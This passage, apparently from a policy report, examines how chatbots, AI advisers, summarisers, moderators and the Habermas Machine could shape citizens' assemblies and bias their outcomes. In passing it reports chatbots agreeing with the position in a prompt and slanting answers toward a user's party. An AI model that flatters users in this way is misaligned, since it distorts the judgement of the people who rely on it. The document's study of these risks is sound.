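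Some jurors have looked for information about their case online, according to research published in 2010 by Cheryl Thomas, a law professor at University College London. REF's *Influencing law, policy and practice in jury trials in the UK* says the research included a survey of 668 jurors in 62 cases. The Independent's *Jurors don't understand judge's directions, study finds* adds that these jurors searched against the judge's instructions.

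Thomas surveyed jurors in England and Wales again in 2012 and 2013. According to University College London's *Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rules on internet use* (2013), 6 per cent had looked up legal terms, 1 per cent had visited the crime scene on sites such as Google Earth, and 1 per cent had looked up people involved in the case. At that last rate, if jurors act independently, a jury of 12 has about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one person who has looked up people involved in the case. The true figures may have been higher, since jurors who had broken the rules had reason not to admit it.

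Chatbots have made this kind of research easier. In June 2026 a court in Georgia stopped jury selection in a murder trial after a prospective juror allegedly asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others who were waiting (Court TV, *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case*, 2026). The same month a Los Angeles judge declared a mistrial in a civil case against the singer Chris Brown because a juror had done research online, not necessarily with AI, and told other jurors about it (Curcio, *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*, 2026).

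If some jurors ignore a judge who can have them prosecuted, some assembly members will ignore an organiser who can at most send them home. Other members may not report them. Thomas found that jurors were less willing to report internet misuse than bullying or jury tampering, because reporting it made them uncomfortable. Organisers could not search members' phones, and even courts struggle to establish what jurors have done with theirs. In the Massachusetts case, a defence lawyer asked the judge to obtain records of one juror's calls and texts during the deliberations. The lawyer's allegation is unproven, and such records would not show what anyone had asked a chatbot.

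The surveys also show that jurors need clearer rules. Twenty-three per cent misunderstood the restrictions on internet use. Most of them thought the rules were stricter than they were, and 16 per cent of all jurors believed they couldn't even check their email. Every juror who received written directions from the judge found them helpful. An assembly could give its members a page of rules on the first morning, with a few examples of what they may ask a chatbot.

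The comparison fails because the rules serve different purposes. A trial is held to decide what happened in a particular case, and a defendant has a right to challenge all the evidence that might lead to a conviction. Members of an assembly are supposed to learn about a subject, and they can ask for more witnesses if the evidence seems insufficient. They should also talk to their neighbours and families, who will have to live with the charges. Forbidding these conversations for four months would cut members off from experience they need, and an organiser could not enforce the ban anyway.

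One reason for the jury rule does apply to assemblies. If a member has read at home that a city abandoned its charges after a year, the economist can't correct her unless she mentions it. Courts deal with this problem by barring outside information. An assembly could instead ask members to share it in the room, where witnesses and other members can respond.

### The case for an AI adviser

If members are going to use chatbots anyway, an organiser might prefer to supply one. Špecián (2024) makes the most developed case for this in *Machine Advisors*, although his proposal is for assemblies of several hundred elected representatives. AI systems would replace human experts in an initial consultation stage. The representatives would then debate among themselves and decide by majority vote.

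Human experts are scarce, busy and often hard to understand, and most stick to one discipline. An AI adviser is always available, explains things in plain words, and can connect the economics of road charges with the law and the engineering. It has no career to protect, but its developers' values will still influence its answers. Špecián considers this a greater danger than invented facts, because a correct but selective answer can impose those values without anybody noticing.

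He relies on three protections. Each representative consults the adviser alone and asks her own questions, so she can form an opinion before she hears everyone else's. People then have to give reasons in debate, which exposes weak claims. The remaining errors will mostly be random and specific to individuals, and will cancel out when the votes are counted.

The last step fails if members rely on the same chatbot. Suppose 101 members each ask a chatbot whether road charges cut traffic for more than a year, each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and every member votes as the answer suggests. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in a billion. If everyone gets the same answer from the same chatbot, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as if one member had asked and decided alone.

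Members who consult the same model aren't independent either, even if their conversations are separate. Personal settings may vary the answers a little. The Princeton audit found that ChatGPT's memory slanted its answers slightly towards the user's own party, and the University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions* describes an older ChatGPT that tended to agree with the position in the prompt. Such errors could cancel out in a vote, but only because they confirm what each member already thought. An error in the model's account of the evidence, however, would reach supporters and opponents alike.

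Debate can catch some shared errors, as it did when workshop participants noticed the difference between emitting less carbon and removing it. But they had learned the difference from another source. Shared errors seem more likely than random ones to survive debate, because people challenge claims that conflict with what they know, and a mistake they have all picked up doesn't. Špecián expects the opposite, that the surviving errors will be random.

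Debate could even strengthen such a mistake. Suppose 40 of the 100 members got the same false claim from a chatbot, and the organiser assigns members to tables of seven at random. About 85 per cent of the tables will then include at least two of those 40. When one of them states the claim and another says "yes, I read that too", the others will reasonably take it as confirmation.

Špecián also cites some evidence that politicians deliberate better than ordinary citizens, and concludes that AI is less likely to manipulate an assembly of politicians than an electorate. That argument doesn't apply to an assembly of ordinary citizens chosen by lot. He accepts that debate and voting may not be enough, and suggests training representatives to question the AI adviser, comparing several models, and having models argue against each other or write dissenting opinions.

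### Rules an assembly could adopt

An organiser has four main options, which can be combined.

| Option | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ban chatbots | Members lose a source of explanations, and the ban is unenforceable at home | Some jurors break a stricter rule with legal penalties |
| Ask members to disclose what they used | A few minutes at each meeting | Little direct evidence; it depends on members' honesty |
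| Supply a shared assistant and keep a log | Preparation for every assembly, and one error can reach everyone | Small trials in Germany and England |
| Show several models' answers side by side | More to read, and false confidence when the models agree | Models from different companies often share a slant |

A complete ban on chatbots would mostly stop conscientious members and give the others a reason to hide where they got their information. It wouldn't keep AI out of the evidence either. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. A narrower ban makes more sense, with members putting their phones away while they discuss and vote, as jurors in Massachusetts must. That would be easy to enforce, and members would have to explain their reasons without help.

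Disclosure is the cheapest option. At the start of each weekend, members could anonymously write on cards any chatbot claims they might use. Staff would look for the original sources, and witnesses would respond to the most important claims. If 15 cards carried the same claim, the organiser would learn that a chatbot might be giving members a shared bias. But disclosure doesn't reveal what a chatbot left out, and members may forget which of their ideas came from one. The organiser could also briefly warn members about slanted answers, since Velez and colleagues cite research in which a short lesson in AI literacy helped people resist political persuasion by AI.

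A shared assistant is easier to check but increases the damage from each mistake. Researchers at Wuppertal built one that draws on a database of the experts' material. They hoped it would answer in simple language and help members who are too shy to ask a question in front of an audience. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes its use in a mini-public on democratic participation in a medium-sized German town. This was the first mini-public in the country to give members an AI system designed for the purpose. Members could question the chatbot whenever they liked, and the researchers observed, surveyed and interviewed them. These methods can show how members felt about the chatbot, but someone also has to check its answers against the documents to see whether they were right.

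Restricting the assistant to the experts' material makes that check possible, but it also prevents the assistant from filling gaps the experts left. If no witness has mentioned night-shift workers, members who ask who pays the most will get an answer that leaves those workers out. The project's leader at the University of Wuppertal acknowledged before the trials that the chatbot might not be worth the effort of preparing it for each assembly.

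The University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) describes two three-hour mini-publics at a community centre in April 2026, the first without an AI assistant and the second with one. With only one group in each condition, any difference between them could be due to who happened to attend. A larger assembly could get better evidence by giving the assistant to a random half of its tables and testing everyone on facts that an independent expert had checked.

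Supplying an assistant may also discourage some people from taking part. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to take part when AI was involved, an effect they call the "AI penalty". If people who distrust AI turn down the invitation more often, the assembly will have too few of them, which would be a particular problem if it has to decide how a government should use AI. Organisers could reduce the problem by making the assistant optional and saying so in the invitation.

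A member who is afraid of looking foolish in front of the other 99 may not want staff to read her questions, so the assistant could log them without names. The organiser could then publish the most common questions with their answers. If 30 members had received a wrong figure, staff could correct it for all of them the following weekend, which they could not do for answers on members' own phones.

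Comparing several models helps members catch only the mistakes that the models don't share. Suppose three models each get 10 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 27 questions, so members will know which answers to distrust, and all three will be wrong together on only about one question in 1,000. But if all three share eight of their ten errors, they will disagree on at most six questions and agree on the wrong answer to eight. The Snapchat reply in the carbon workshop was a small example of a second opinion that added little.

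Models can be more useful to members as a source of questions than of verdicts. Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish tools that do people's thinking for them from tools that strengthen it. An AI system that weighs the arguments about road charges and presents a conclusion belongs to the first group, while one that sorts members' own questions for the experts can belong to the second. A member could ask three models for the strongest objections to the charges, then ask the economist about the two she finds most convincing. The economist can tell her if an objection is made up, but the assembly still needs someone who drives to work late at night to point out the effect on night-shift workers if all three models have left it out.

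## AI that moderates, summarises and drafts for an assembly

A member who distrusts chatbots can choose not to use one, but she can't avoid software that the organiser installs for everyone. If a program allots speaking turns, it controls when she can speak. If a program summarises the discussion at her table of seven, the other 93 members will know her opinion only from the summary.

Organisers are interested in these tools because skilled facilitators are scarce, interpreters are expensive, and turning several days of discussion into agreed text takes many hours.

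| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How it can steer members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Who is speaking, for how long and sometimes what they say | Turns, prompts and changes of topic | Cutting short a point that needs more time |
| Translator | Speech or text in one language | The same in another | Losing nuance, especially in smaller languages |
| Summariser | Transcripts or written opinions | A shorter text | Leaving out what only a few people said |
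| Drafter | Opinions and criticisms | A proposed joint statement | Deciding which compromises members get to consider |
| Simulated citizen | A person's description or past answers | Invented opinions | Standing in for people who would have said something else |

### Software that runs the conversation

The Stanford lab that Fishkin directs has an online platform where small groups can talk by video without a human moderator. The platform gives everyone the same amount of speaking time, stops speakers when their time runs out, and privately prompts people who have been silent for a while. In an essay in the collection by Barry and colleagues, the lab's associate director, Alice Siu, describes large multilingual events held on the platform, including a forum on Canadian foreign policy and one for Meta.

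People who have used the platform seem satisfied with it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which participants rated discussions moderated by the platform as highly as those moderated by people, for example on whether the group considered opposing arguments. A timer also can't argue for or against road charges, so it can't push votes towards one side as the scripted moderators at Yale did.

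But equal time doesn't give everyone an equal chance to be understood. Chwalisz and colleagues object that some people need longer than others to make a point, and that a quiet person may want to listen for most of a session before speaking. A facilitator they quote thought a rigid limit could make some people anxious enough to withdraw. The home carer at the road-charging assembly might need four uninterrupted minutes to explain why she drives into the city six times a day, while the van driver might need only one minute.

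A fixed time limit is at least a rule that everyone can see. Software that decides when a group has finished with a topic makes a judgement, and makes it the same way at every table. If it always moves on from exemptions too early, comparing the tables will not reveal the error.

Some online forums use AI to soften harsh language before anyone else reads it. This may prevent a quarrel between strangers, but it also removes information. If a van driver writes that a proposed charge will finish him, but the others read that he has concerns about costs, they won't know how much is at stake for him.

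Taiwan has used software to assist a group's discussion rather than to lead it. About 400 people met in 45 rooms to discuss what to do about online fakes. In each room, participants could see a transcript, how far they agreed, and how their ideas might fit together. The software helped the organisers finish an overall report the same day, a job that would normally have taken several days. More than 85 per cent of participants then endorsed the final package of policies.

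The speed was valuable because people could check the report while they still remembered what they had said. The vote is weaker evidence that the report was complete, since someone whose idea was missing could still like the rest and vote for it.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The best-studied drafting tool is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who saw reasoned discussion as the basis of democracy. It looks for a statement that a group with differing opinions will endorse:

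1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate statements, perhaps 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The program counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It runs this simulated election several times to produce a few finalists.
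5. The people rank the finalists themselves and write criticisms of the one that wins.
6. The first model uses the criticisms to write new candidates, and the program holds another round of simulated elections. The people rank the new finalists, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose five members are discussing road charges, and the candidates are a flat charge, a charge with exemptions for carers, and no charge. The second model predicts that two members prefer the flat charge, then exemptions, then no charge. It predicts the reverse order for two others. It predicts that the fifth member, the home carer, prefers exemptions, then the flat charge, then no charge.

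Exemptions beat both the flat charge and no charge, each by three votes to two. Only one person ranked exemptions first, but they won because everyone else ranked them second. This compromise would have lost an election that counted only first choices.

Now suppose the carer wrote only two vague lines, and the model wrongly predicts that she likes the flat charge best and exemptions second. The flat charge then beats each of the others by three votes to two. Unless exemptions win one of the other simulated elections, members won't see them among the finalists. The carer can still ask for them in her criticism, but she has to notice they are missing and write more clearly than before.

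Tessler and colleagues warn that the second model may misread people who struggle to explain their views or who don't write in standard English. They suggest showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them. An assembly should insist on this, since it takes a few minutes and the people most likely to be misread are often those the organisers worked hardest to include in the lottery.

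The result also depends on how the rankings are counted. In the second version of the example, the flat charge wins although two of the five members rank it last. A method that rejected any option a member ranked last would have picked exemptions, even with the carer's ranking wrong. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a statement hardly counts as common ground if a minority had no influence on it, and looks for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion.

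### The 2024 trials

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published their trials of the machine in 2024. Groups of up to five people in the UK spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. About 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by people acting as mediators. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

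Groups were less divided afterwards, and they preferred the revised statements to the first ones. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to the size of each side, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more than their share. When the researchers repeated the experiment as a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK public, people's positions again moved closer together on some topics.

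The 56 to 44 preference for the AI over human mediators is modest, and those mediators were not professional facilitators with a whole weekend to work. The virtual assembly's participants resembled those of a real one, but they heard no witnesses, never spoke to each other, and only exchanged written messages with a program.

The language model was also small and is now several generations old. Current models write far better, but this may help less than expected, because the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than the quality of the drafting did. An organiser who simply asks a current chatbot for a consensus statement leaves that election out. The small model that predicted rankings, which the researchers had trained on people's real choices, also predicted them better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time.

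### Common ground can be false

The machine was built to find statements that people would endorse, and its developers deliberately did not account for whether the opinions behind them were well informed. This is the most serious gap for an assembly that is supposed to resist AI-shaped opinion. Suppose again that 70 of the 100 members wrongly believe that road charges closed a third of the shops wherever cities tried them. A statement that begins "We are worried about the damage to shops" will do well in every simulated election because so many members share that belief. The members will then approve the statement by a large majority, which will make it look like a success.

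Criticism might not help either, because only the other 30 members have any reason to object, and the program treats a factual correction as one more opinion to accommodate. The revised statement may say that "some of us are less worried about shops", which presents a factual question as a matter of preference.

In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues propose adding expert witnesses, an AI system that answers questions from vetted material, or a process in which participants attach factual notes to each other's claims. They also warn that such additions could easily end up "cooking the books" by silencing minority views. For a citizens' assembly, the simplest solution is to use the AI only after members have heard and questioned witnesses, and to have someone check the facts in every draft.

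Tessler and colleagues list other things the trials left out. People who never meet have little chance to build trust in each other, which they may need when they later have to defend a joint decision. Participants had nothing to gain by lying, but an assembly member who knows how the machine works might exaggerate her opinion to move the statement closer to it. And a program that had to satisfy thousands of people at once might produce a statement so bland that nobody could object to it.

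Some critics reject the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that designing a system to produce consensus goes against Habermas's own theory, which doesn't require discussion to aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues could reply that common ground can include an agreed account of what people disagree about. Such an account would often be more useful to a minister than a vague agreement, but a program that picks the most popular statement won't produce one unless the organiser asks for it.

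### How a summary loses a tenth of the members

Summaries can leave out what a minority wants, even though they look more harmless than drafts because they propose nothing. Suppose 10 of the 100 members, mostly carers and night-shift workers, want a limit on what anyone can pay in a day. The organiser seats everyone at random at ten tables of ten. A program summarises each table's discussion, keeping any point that at least three people made. It then summarises the ten summaries, keeping any point that appears in at least three of them.

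The ten members who want a limit will usually be scattered around the room. Any given table has about a 6 per cent chance of seating three or more of them. In 47 per cent of seating plans no table has that many, and the idea disappears at the first step. To survive the second step, it needs three supporters at each of three tables, which takes nine of the ten and happens in fewer than one seating plan in 1,000.

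Together, the two rules almost always delete what a tenth of the members think, though neither rule is unreasonable or has anything to do with road charges. If the program had read all 100 members' comments at once and kept every point that ten people made, it would have included the daily limit. A real language model has no fixed cut-off like this, so the loss is harder to predict.

Tessler and colleagues suggest including more people by summarising in layers, first for 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables, then for ten clusters of tables, then for everyone. They point out that participants could inspect the text at each level. This is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions, but only if the people at each table check for omissions before the next layer begins.

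*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured the loss in 18 language models. The researchers first had 4,500 Americans write their own opinion on a question and rate an AI-written summary of other people's opinions. They used these ratings to train another model to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two of the questions and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. On tariffs, summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Gaps between randomly picked groups were only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance can't explain the result.

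They also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as one that connected tariffs with conversations about race. Summaries underrepresented these too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. The people who held them were mostly not the people who felt they were in a minority. Many who felt that way had written something quite common, often hesitantly, and many with unusual ideas didn't realise their ideas were unusual. A summary could underrepresent a carer who says "I'm not sure, but for me it would be six times" both because the carer may feel in a minority and because the point is unusual.

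The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the difference between the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models, which was about 0.07, so choosing a better model would not obviously solve the problem. One reason for caution is that the trained judge agreed with people only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.48, although general-purpose models did much worse. Another is that the researchers compared models with each other, not with human note-takers, who also lose details, like the facilitator who reduced the carer's story to "cost to workers".

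The loss may also depend on political side. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built AI stand-ins for members of the Swiss parliament from their records and had them write joint statements for their parties. The statements covered more of the differences within the parties than official press releases did, but mainly for parties of the left and centre. If the same happened in an assembly, a summary might cover the reasons of right-wing opponents of road charges in less detail than other members' reasons.

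Members could also try to manipulate a summary. Gudiño-Rosero found that statements written to sway the software often succeed with small language models, especially when opinion is evenly split, but that safeguards greatly reduce the effect. An assembly is safer than a public website because the organiser knows who wrote each statement and a facilitator can check them all. At two minutes each, reading 100 statements takes under three and a half hours. Summaries of the thousands of submissions from outside the assembly need more protection.

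Even with honest input, a summariser that rewrites people's words could give every table's summary the same slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in writing tools.

### Trials in real assemblies

In Esch-sur-Alzette, a town in Luxembourg, a citizens' assembly of 40 people deliberated in seven languages. Software from the Dutch company Dembrane recorded the small groups. After facilitators had reviewed the summaries, each member got one in their own language at the end of the day. Chwalisz and colleagues present this as a good use of AI because it gave members a starting point to revise together rather than a conclusion.

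The case for AI is strongest in translation, because people who can't follow the discussion can't deliberate, and few towns can pay for interpreters in seven languages at every table. But AI translates best between languages with a lot of written material, so members who speak smaller languages may get a poorer version of the debate. The assembly also had no comparison group, and one of the people who co-wrote the account of it co-founded Dembrane.

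Organisers in Japan use AI before the discussion starts. After an expert has spoken and taken questions, each member works alone, answering questions in an app called Cartographer about what they think and what they still don't understand. The table then looks at everyone's answers on a screen. This resembles the advice from research on hidden profiles that members should share what they know before they argue, and it means the carer's fact can appear on the screen even if she is slow to speak.

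Shutaro Aoyama, one of the app's developers, warns that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries can shape what people think, and that people may mistake a tidy opinion generated by the app for their own. Aoyama calls this "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience). An organiser could test for it by giving half the members the questions in a different order and comparing the two groups' answers.

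*Supporting Citizens’ Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish pilot in winter 2025, in which a citizens' assembly on energy consumption used generative AI to help members produce a written statement. The paper discusses using AI for tasks such as formulating questions for experts and summarising, prioritising and editing the arguments.

These tasks differ in how much they leave to members. Editing a sentence that members have agreed on is a minor task, and they can see at once whether the meaning has changed. Prioritising arguments means deciding which ones matter, which is most of what an assembly is for. The researchers surveyed members and facilitators and observed the meetings. This is a good way to learn which tasks people were glad to hand over, but it can't show whether the statement would have been better or worse without AI. That would require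 a second group working on the same question without AI. A test of the question-answering chatbot that Blank studied in Germany would also need such a group.

### Why simulated citizens cannot replace members

All these tools still need people to turn up, read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the real limit on participation, because participants must keep coming back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator is. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

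There is some evidence that such representatives can predict opinions. Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than assuming that everyone always sides with their own candidate. Adding the models' predictions to the choices of a random sample of volunteers also gave a more accurate estimate of what all the volunteers wanted than the sample alone. This could help a government that needs a quick estimate of public opinion.

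Such predictions don't meet an assembly's needs, because they came from choices people had already made, while assembly members are supposed to hear new evidence and may change their minds. Gudiño-Rosero accepts that systems built on past records can be poor guides when something unexpected happens. The table could not have learned about the home carer's six trips from a model of her unless somebody had already recorded them.

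Simulation would also make shared bias worse. Suppose 1,000 simulated citizens all run on one language model and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure). By the formula used earlier for members of an assembly, they are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about five independent people. If AI-mediated information has misled the public, an AI model trained on much of the same text is poorly suited to detecting the problem.

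Nobody could defend the result of simulating a population to a minister as their own. Chwalisz and colleagues add that a simulated population learns nothing and leaves no citizen more capable than before. In the collection by Barry and colleagues, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels raise the issue of consent, because these systems can use people's data to speak for them without their permission.

Simulated people can be useful in smaller roles. Novice facilitators could practise on a simulated argument before facing a real one. In *The Empty Chair* (2025), Fulay, Dimitrakopoulou and Roy used AI-generated characters to voice perspectives missing from an assembly's discussion. The four facilitators who used the tool found it quick and easy, and one said it took members deeper into "perspectives that they totally missed". They also reported some discomfort with the mixture of realism and fiction.

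The road-charging assembly could use such a character to discover that it has forgotten night-shift workers, then find one to testify. Chwalisz and colleagues point to the Irish assembly on abortion, where testimony from people affected by the law was among the most important moments. They doubt that a language model could have had the same effect.

### Do members lose skills?

The main objection in the July 2026 report by Chwalisz and colleagues is that AI can take over the work that makes people better citizens. They compare the abilities that deliberation needs to muscles, which weaken without use, and name seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Their test for a tool, which comes from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, is what people can still do when it is taken away. Someone who has trained with an abacus can calculate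 without one, but someone who has relied on satellite navigation may get lost without it.

They cite an experiment in which people who had used AI for only ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they no longer had it. They also report that facilitators have seen the energy in the room drop when AI takes over sorting members' ideas into themes. One facilitator called that sorting "the heart of the process".

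The objection applies more to some tools than to others. Chwalisz and colleagues think automating transcription, translation and scheduling does almost no harm, since taking notes doesn't make anyone a better citizen. They think a first-pass AI summary may be worth having despite its drawbacks if members then question and rewrite it. They would not give AI the work of making sense of the discussion.

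Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that traditional assemblies reach a few hundred people at most, so nearly everyone else gets no practice in deliberating. When AI helps people reflect, summarises and moderates, the cost of an additional participant is mostly computing, which has been getting about ten times cheaper every year. Ten thousand people who each deliberate a little might gain more in total than a hundred who deliberate a lot.

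The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Enríquez and colleagues also want AI to support citizens' judgement without replacing it, and would keep language models away from formal decisions. Chwalisz and colleagues admit that few tools have undergone Krakauer's test and that they are mostly reasoning about likely effects. A ten-minute mathematics task is also very different from four weekends of discussion.

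The skills have a more immediate use, though, in an assembly meant to protect independent judgement, because members who let a program sort the arguments may not know why one argument prevailed.

### Politics and public distrust

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also summarises a 2025 critique by Oleart and Palomo Hernández of technosolutionism, the belief that technology can fix political problems. They argue that technosolutionism takes the politics out of public decisions and bypasses the organisations, such as parties and unions, that usually mediate between citizens and the state. In separate work, Palomo Hernández argues that a deliberation tool's targets, training data and methods of combining opinions contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

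An advocate of assemblies could answer that a lottery also bypasses parties, even without software, and that a 75 per cent threshold is also a choice about what counts as agreement. But members can see a threshold and argue about it, which they can't easily do with a model's training data. The critique is therefore stronger against a drafting tool than against translation, and strongest where a government uses software instead of holding meetings.

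Using AI in these roles also adds its supplier to the parties that could capture an assembly. The supplier's summariser processes every discussion, and some of the leading tools come from firms with a large stake in AI policy. Members discussing how strictly to regulate Google would have good reason to refuse a drafting tool from Google DeepMind, however well it had performed in trials. Chwalisz and colleagues recommend open models, or models that public institutions develop, partly because an assembly that depends on a few large companies is exposed to their prices and to political disputes between countries.

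A German survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch has already found public distrust of AI in deliberation. They showed each respondent six tasks from a list of twelve, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and selecting a balanced group, and randomly described three as the work of AI and three as the work of people. They found an "AI penalty": respondents were less willing to take part when a task was described as AI's work. Respondents also expected the discussion to be of lower quality. Both effects were weaker among people who saw benefits in AI or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and stronger among those who worried about its risks.

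People who have used such tools are more positive. Most participants in the Habermas Machine trials said they liked the process, and almost none felt pressure to adopt a particular view. But they had agreed to take part, so their answers don't show what people who would have declined think. Suppose 40 per cent of the public distrusts AI and is half as likely as others to volunteer for an AI-run assembly. Then only 25 per cent of volunteers will distrust it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that this divide doesn't follow familiar ones such as education, so the usual quotas wouldn't correct it. An organiser who plans to use AI would also need a quota for attitudes to AI.

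### Checks on the tools

An organiser can publish the instructions for every tool before the first weekend, along with the model's name and version. Supporters and opponents of road charges could then look for a line that favours one side, as researchers could with Grok, whose instructions X publishes. Reading the instructions would not reveal a slanted model, so both campaigns could also test the summariser on a discussion they have made up, in which they know exactly who said what.

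As a second check, two people who haven't seen the AI's summary could listen to recordings of a few tables, if members agree, and list every separate point. Staff would then pick 30 of these points at random and look for them in the AI's summary. If the program omits one point in ten, this check has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing point. The same test is worth running on a human note-taker's summary, because a tired person doing the program's job might miss just as many points.

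Members should approve the wording before it leaves their table, but a show of hands isn't enough, because a fluent summary can convince people that it contains what they meant when it doesn't. Before members see the summary, the organiser could ask each of them to write down the one thing they most want the other tables to know, and then to look for it in the text. The carer would find out within a minute whether her six trips were still there. If the table disagreed with her, the summary could keep her point and record the disagreement. For a final recommendation, members who voted against could add a short statement in their own words that no program has edited.

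The most informative check is to assign tables at random to AI or human support. An assembly of 100 might have seven tables of each kind. If the share of members' points that reach the summary varies between tables with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 15 × √(2/7), or about 8 points. A gap of less than about 16 points could then easily be due to chance. Pooling the results of four assemblies with the same design would lower that threshold to about 8 points.

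The same experiment could test the skills objection. A week after the last meeting, an interviewer could ask members to explain one recommendation and the best argument against it, without notes or a phone. The interviewer wouldn't know which kind of table each member had sat at.

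## How an assembly's judgement reaches the wider public

Even if every member of the road-charging assembly can explain its recommendations and the best arguments against them, millions of other people still know only what chatbots, search summaries and campaigns have told them about road charges. The members' judgement protects those people only if the government acts on it or enough of them learn from it before making up their own minds.

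### Who has the final say

Most assemblies only advise, so a government can drop the proposals it dislikes, as France's did. But it can also promise in advance to put an assembly's proposal to the voters. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, describe how the Canadian province of British Columbia did this in 2004. Its assembly, which included a man and a woman from every electoral district, spent ten months studying voting systems, holding public hearings and deliberating. More than 90 per cent of the members backed the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters said yes, but the law required 60 per cent, so the proposal failed.

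A referendum also returns the decision to people whose opinions AI may have shaped. If slanted search summaries have turned six in every hundred voters against road charges, the assembly's report has to win back about as many to offset this.

A binding assembly would avoid this problem, because its own vote would settle the matter. But it would also be a more valuable target for capture, and if members shared a false belief with the public, no later vote could correct the result. Few assemblies have had such power, so there is little evidence on how members would use it. As a compromise, the government could commit to a procedure, such as a vote in parliament on every recommendation within six months.

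An advisory assembly's influence is hard to judge. Jacquet and van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, found that some researchers check whether decisions match the recommendations, while others look at whether policymakers considered the recommendations. A decision can match a recommendation without having been influenced by it. If a ministry had already planned eight of an assembly's ten recommendations and adopts only those eight, the assembly will appear to have an 80 per cent success rate even though it changed nothing.

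### Tasks that suit an assembly

An assembly can take four months to set up before members hear any witnesses. That delay is acceptable for questions about what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those things. The French convention took on such a question when it looked for fair ways to meet a fixed emissions target. An assembly on AI could consider how much risk to accept from more powerful systems in return for better medicine.

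Assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing technical failures. If an AI system gets into a hospital's computers, specialists have to find out how within hours. Assembly members could understand the outline of what happened, but they lack the expertise to find the cause, and sharing the technical details with 100 people could help somebody repeat the attack.

An assembly also cannot choose the response to an emergency, which may be over before the invitations go out. But it could decide beforehand when officials may order a company to switch off a model, for how long, and what they must tell the public. After an emergency, another assembly could review whether the officials had followed those rules. This would resemble the oversight role that Bagg proposes for randomly selected citizens. But nobody can foresee every emergency, and the reviewers would depend on records that the officials had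 kept.

It is also hard to leave values to citizens and facts to experts, because value judgements can depend on the facts. Members might accept a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster but not a one in 100 chance, and experts estimate that chance. An assembly that only sets values therefore still needs protection against slanted evidence.

### Mini-publics as trusted sources

The other route is through public opinion. Mark Warren, a political theorist, and John Gastil, a communication scholar, start from the fact that nobody has time to study every public question, so people have to trust somebody else on most of them. On their account, trusting someone about a subject means judging that they are competent and have your interests in mind. If both are true, you can stop checking on them and spend your time on other things.

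People can find out fairly easily whether a doctor is qualified, but in politics the people who know most about a subject usually have a side to defend. They are prone to motivated reasoning, which means accepting evidence that suits their goals and finding fault with the rest. People without a side are less prone to it, but they mostly know little. Warren and Gastil argue that mini-publics can bring together people who know the subject but mostly have no side. The lottery avoids selecting people for the strength of their opinions, and the evidence and discussion make the members competent.

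Warren and Gastil call this kind of trust "facilitative" because it is meant to help people judge for themselves rather than replace their judgement. A chatbot saves effort in a similar way, but its users can seldom see its instructions or training, while anyone can find out how an assembly's members were chosen and whom they heard.

British Columbia's referendum gives the idea some support. Most voters knew little about the proposed voting system, and many seem to have asked instead who was proposing it. According to a survey that Warren and Gastil cite, about three fifths of voters mainly wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like them. A more educated group also asked whether the members were competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes.

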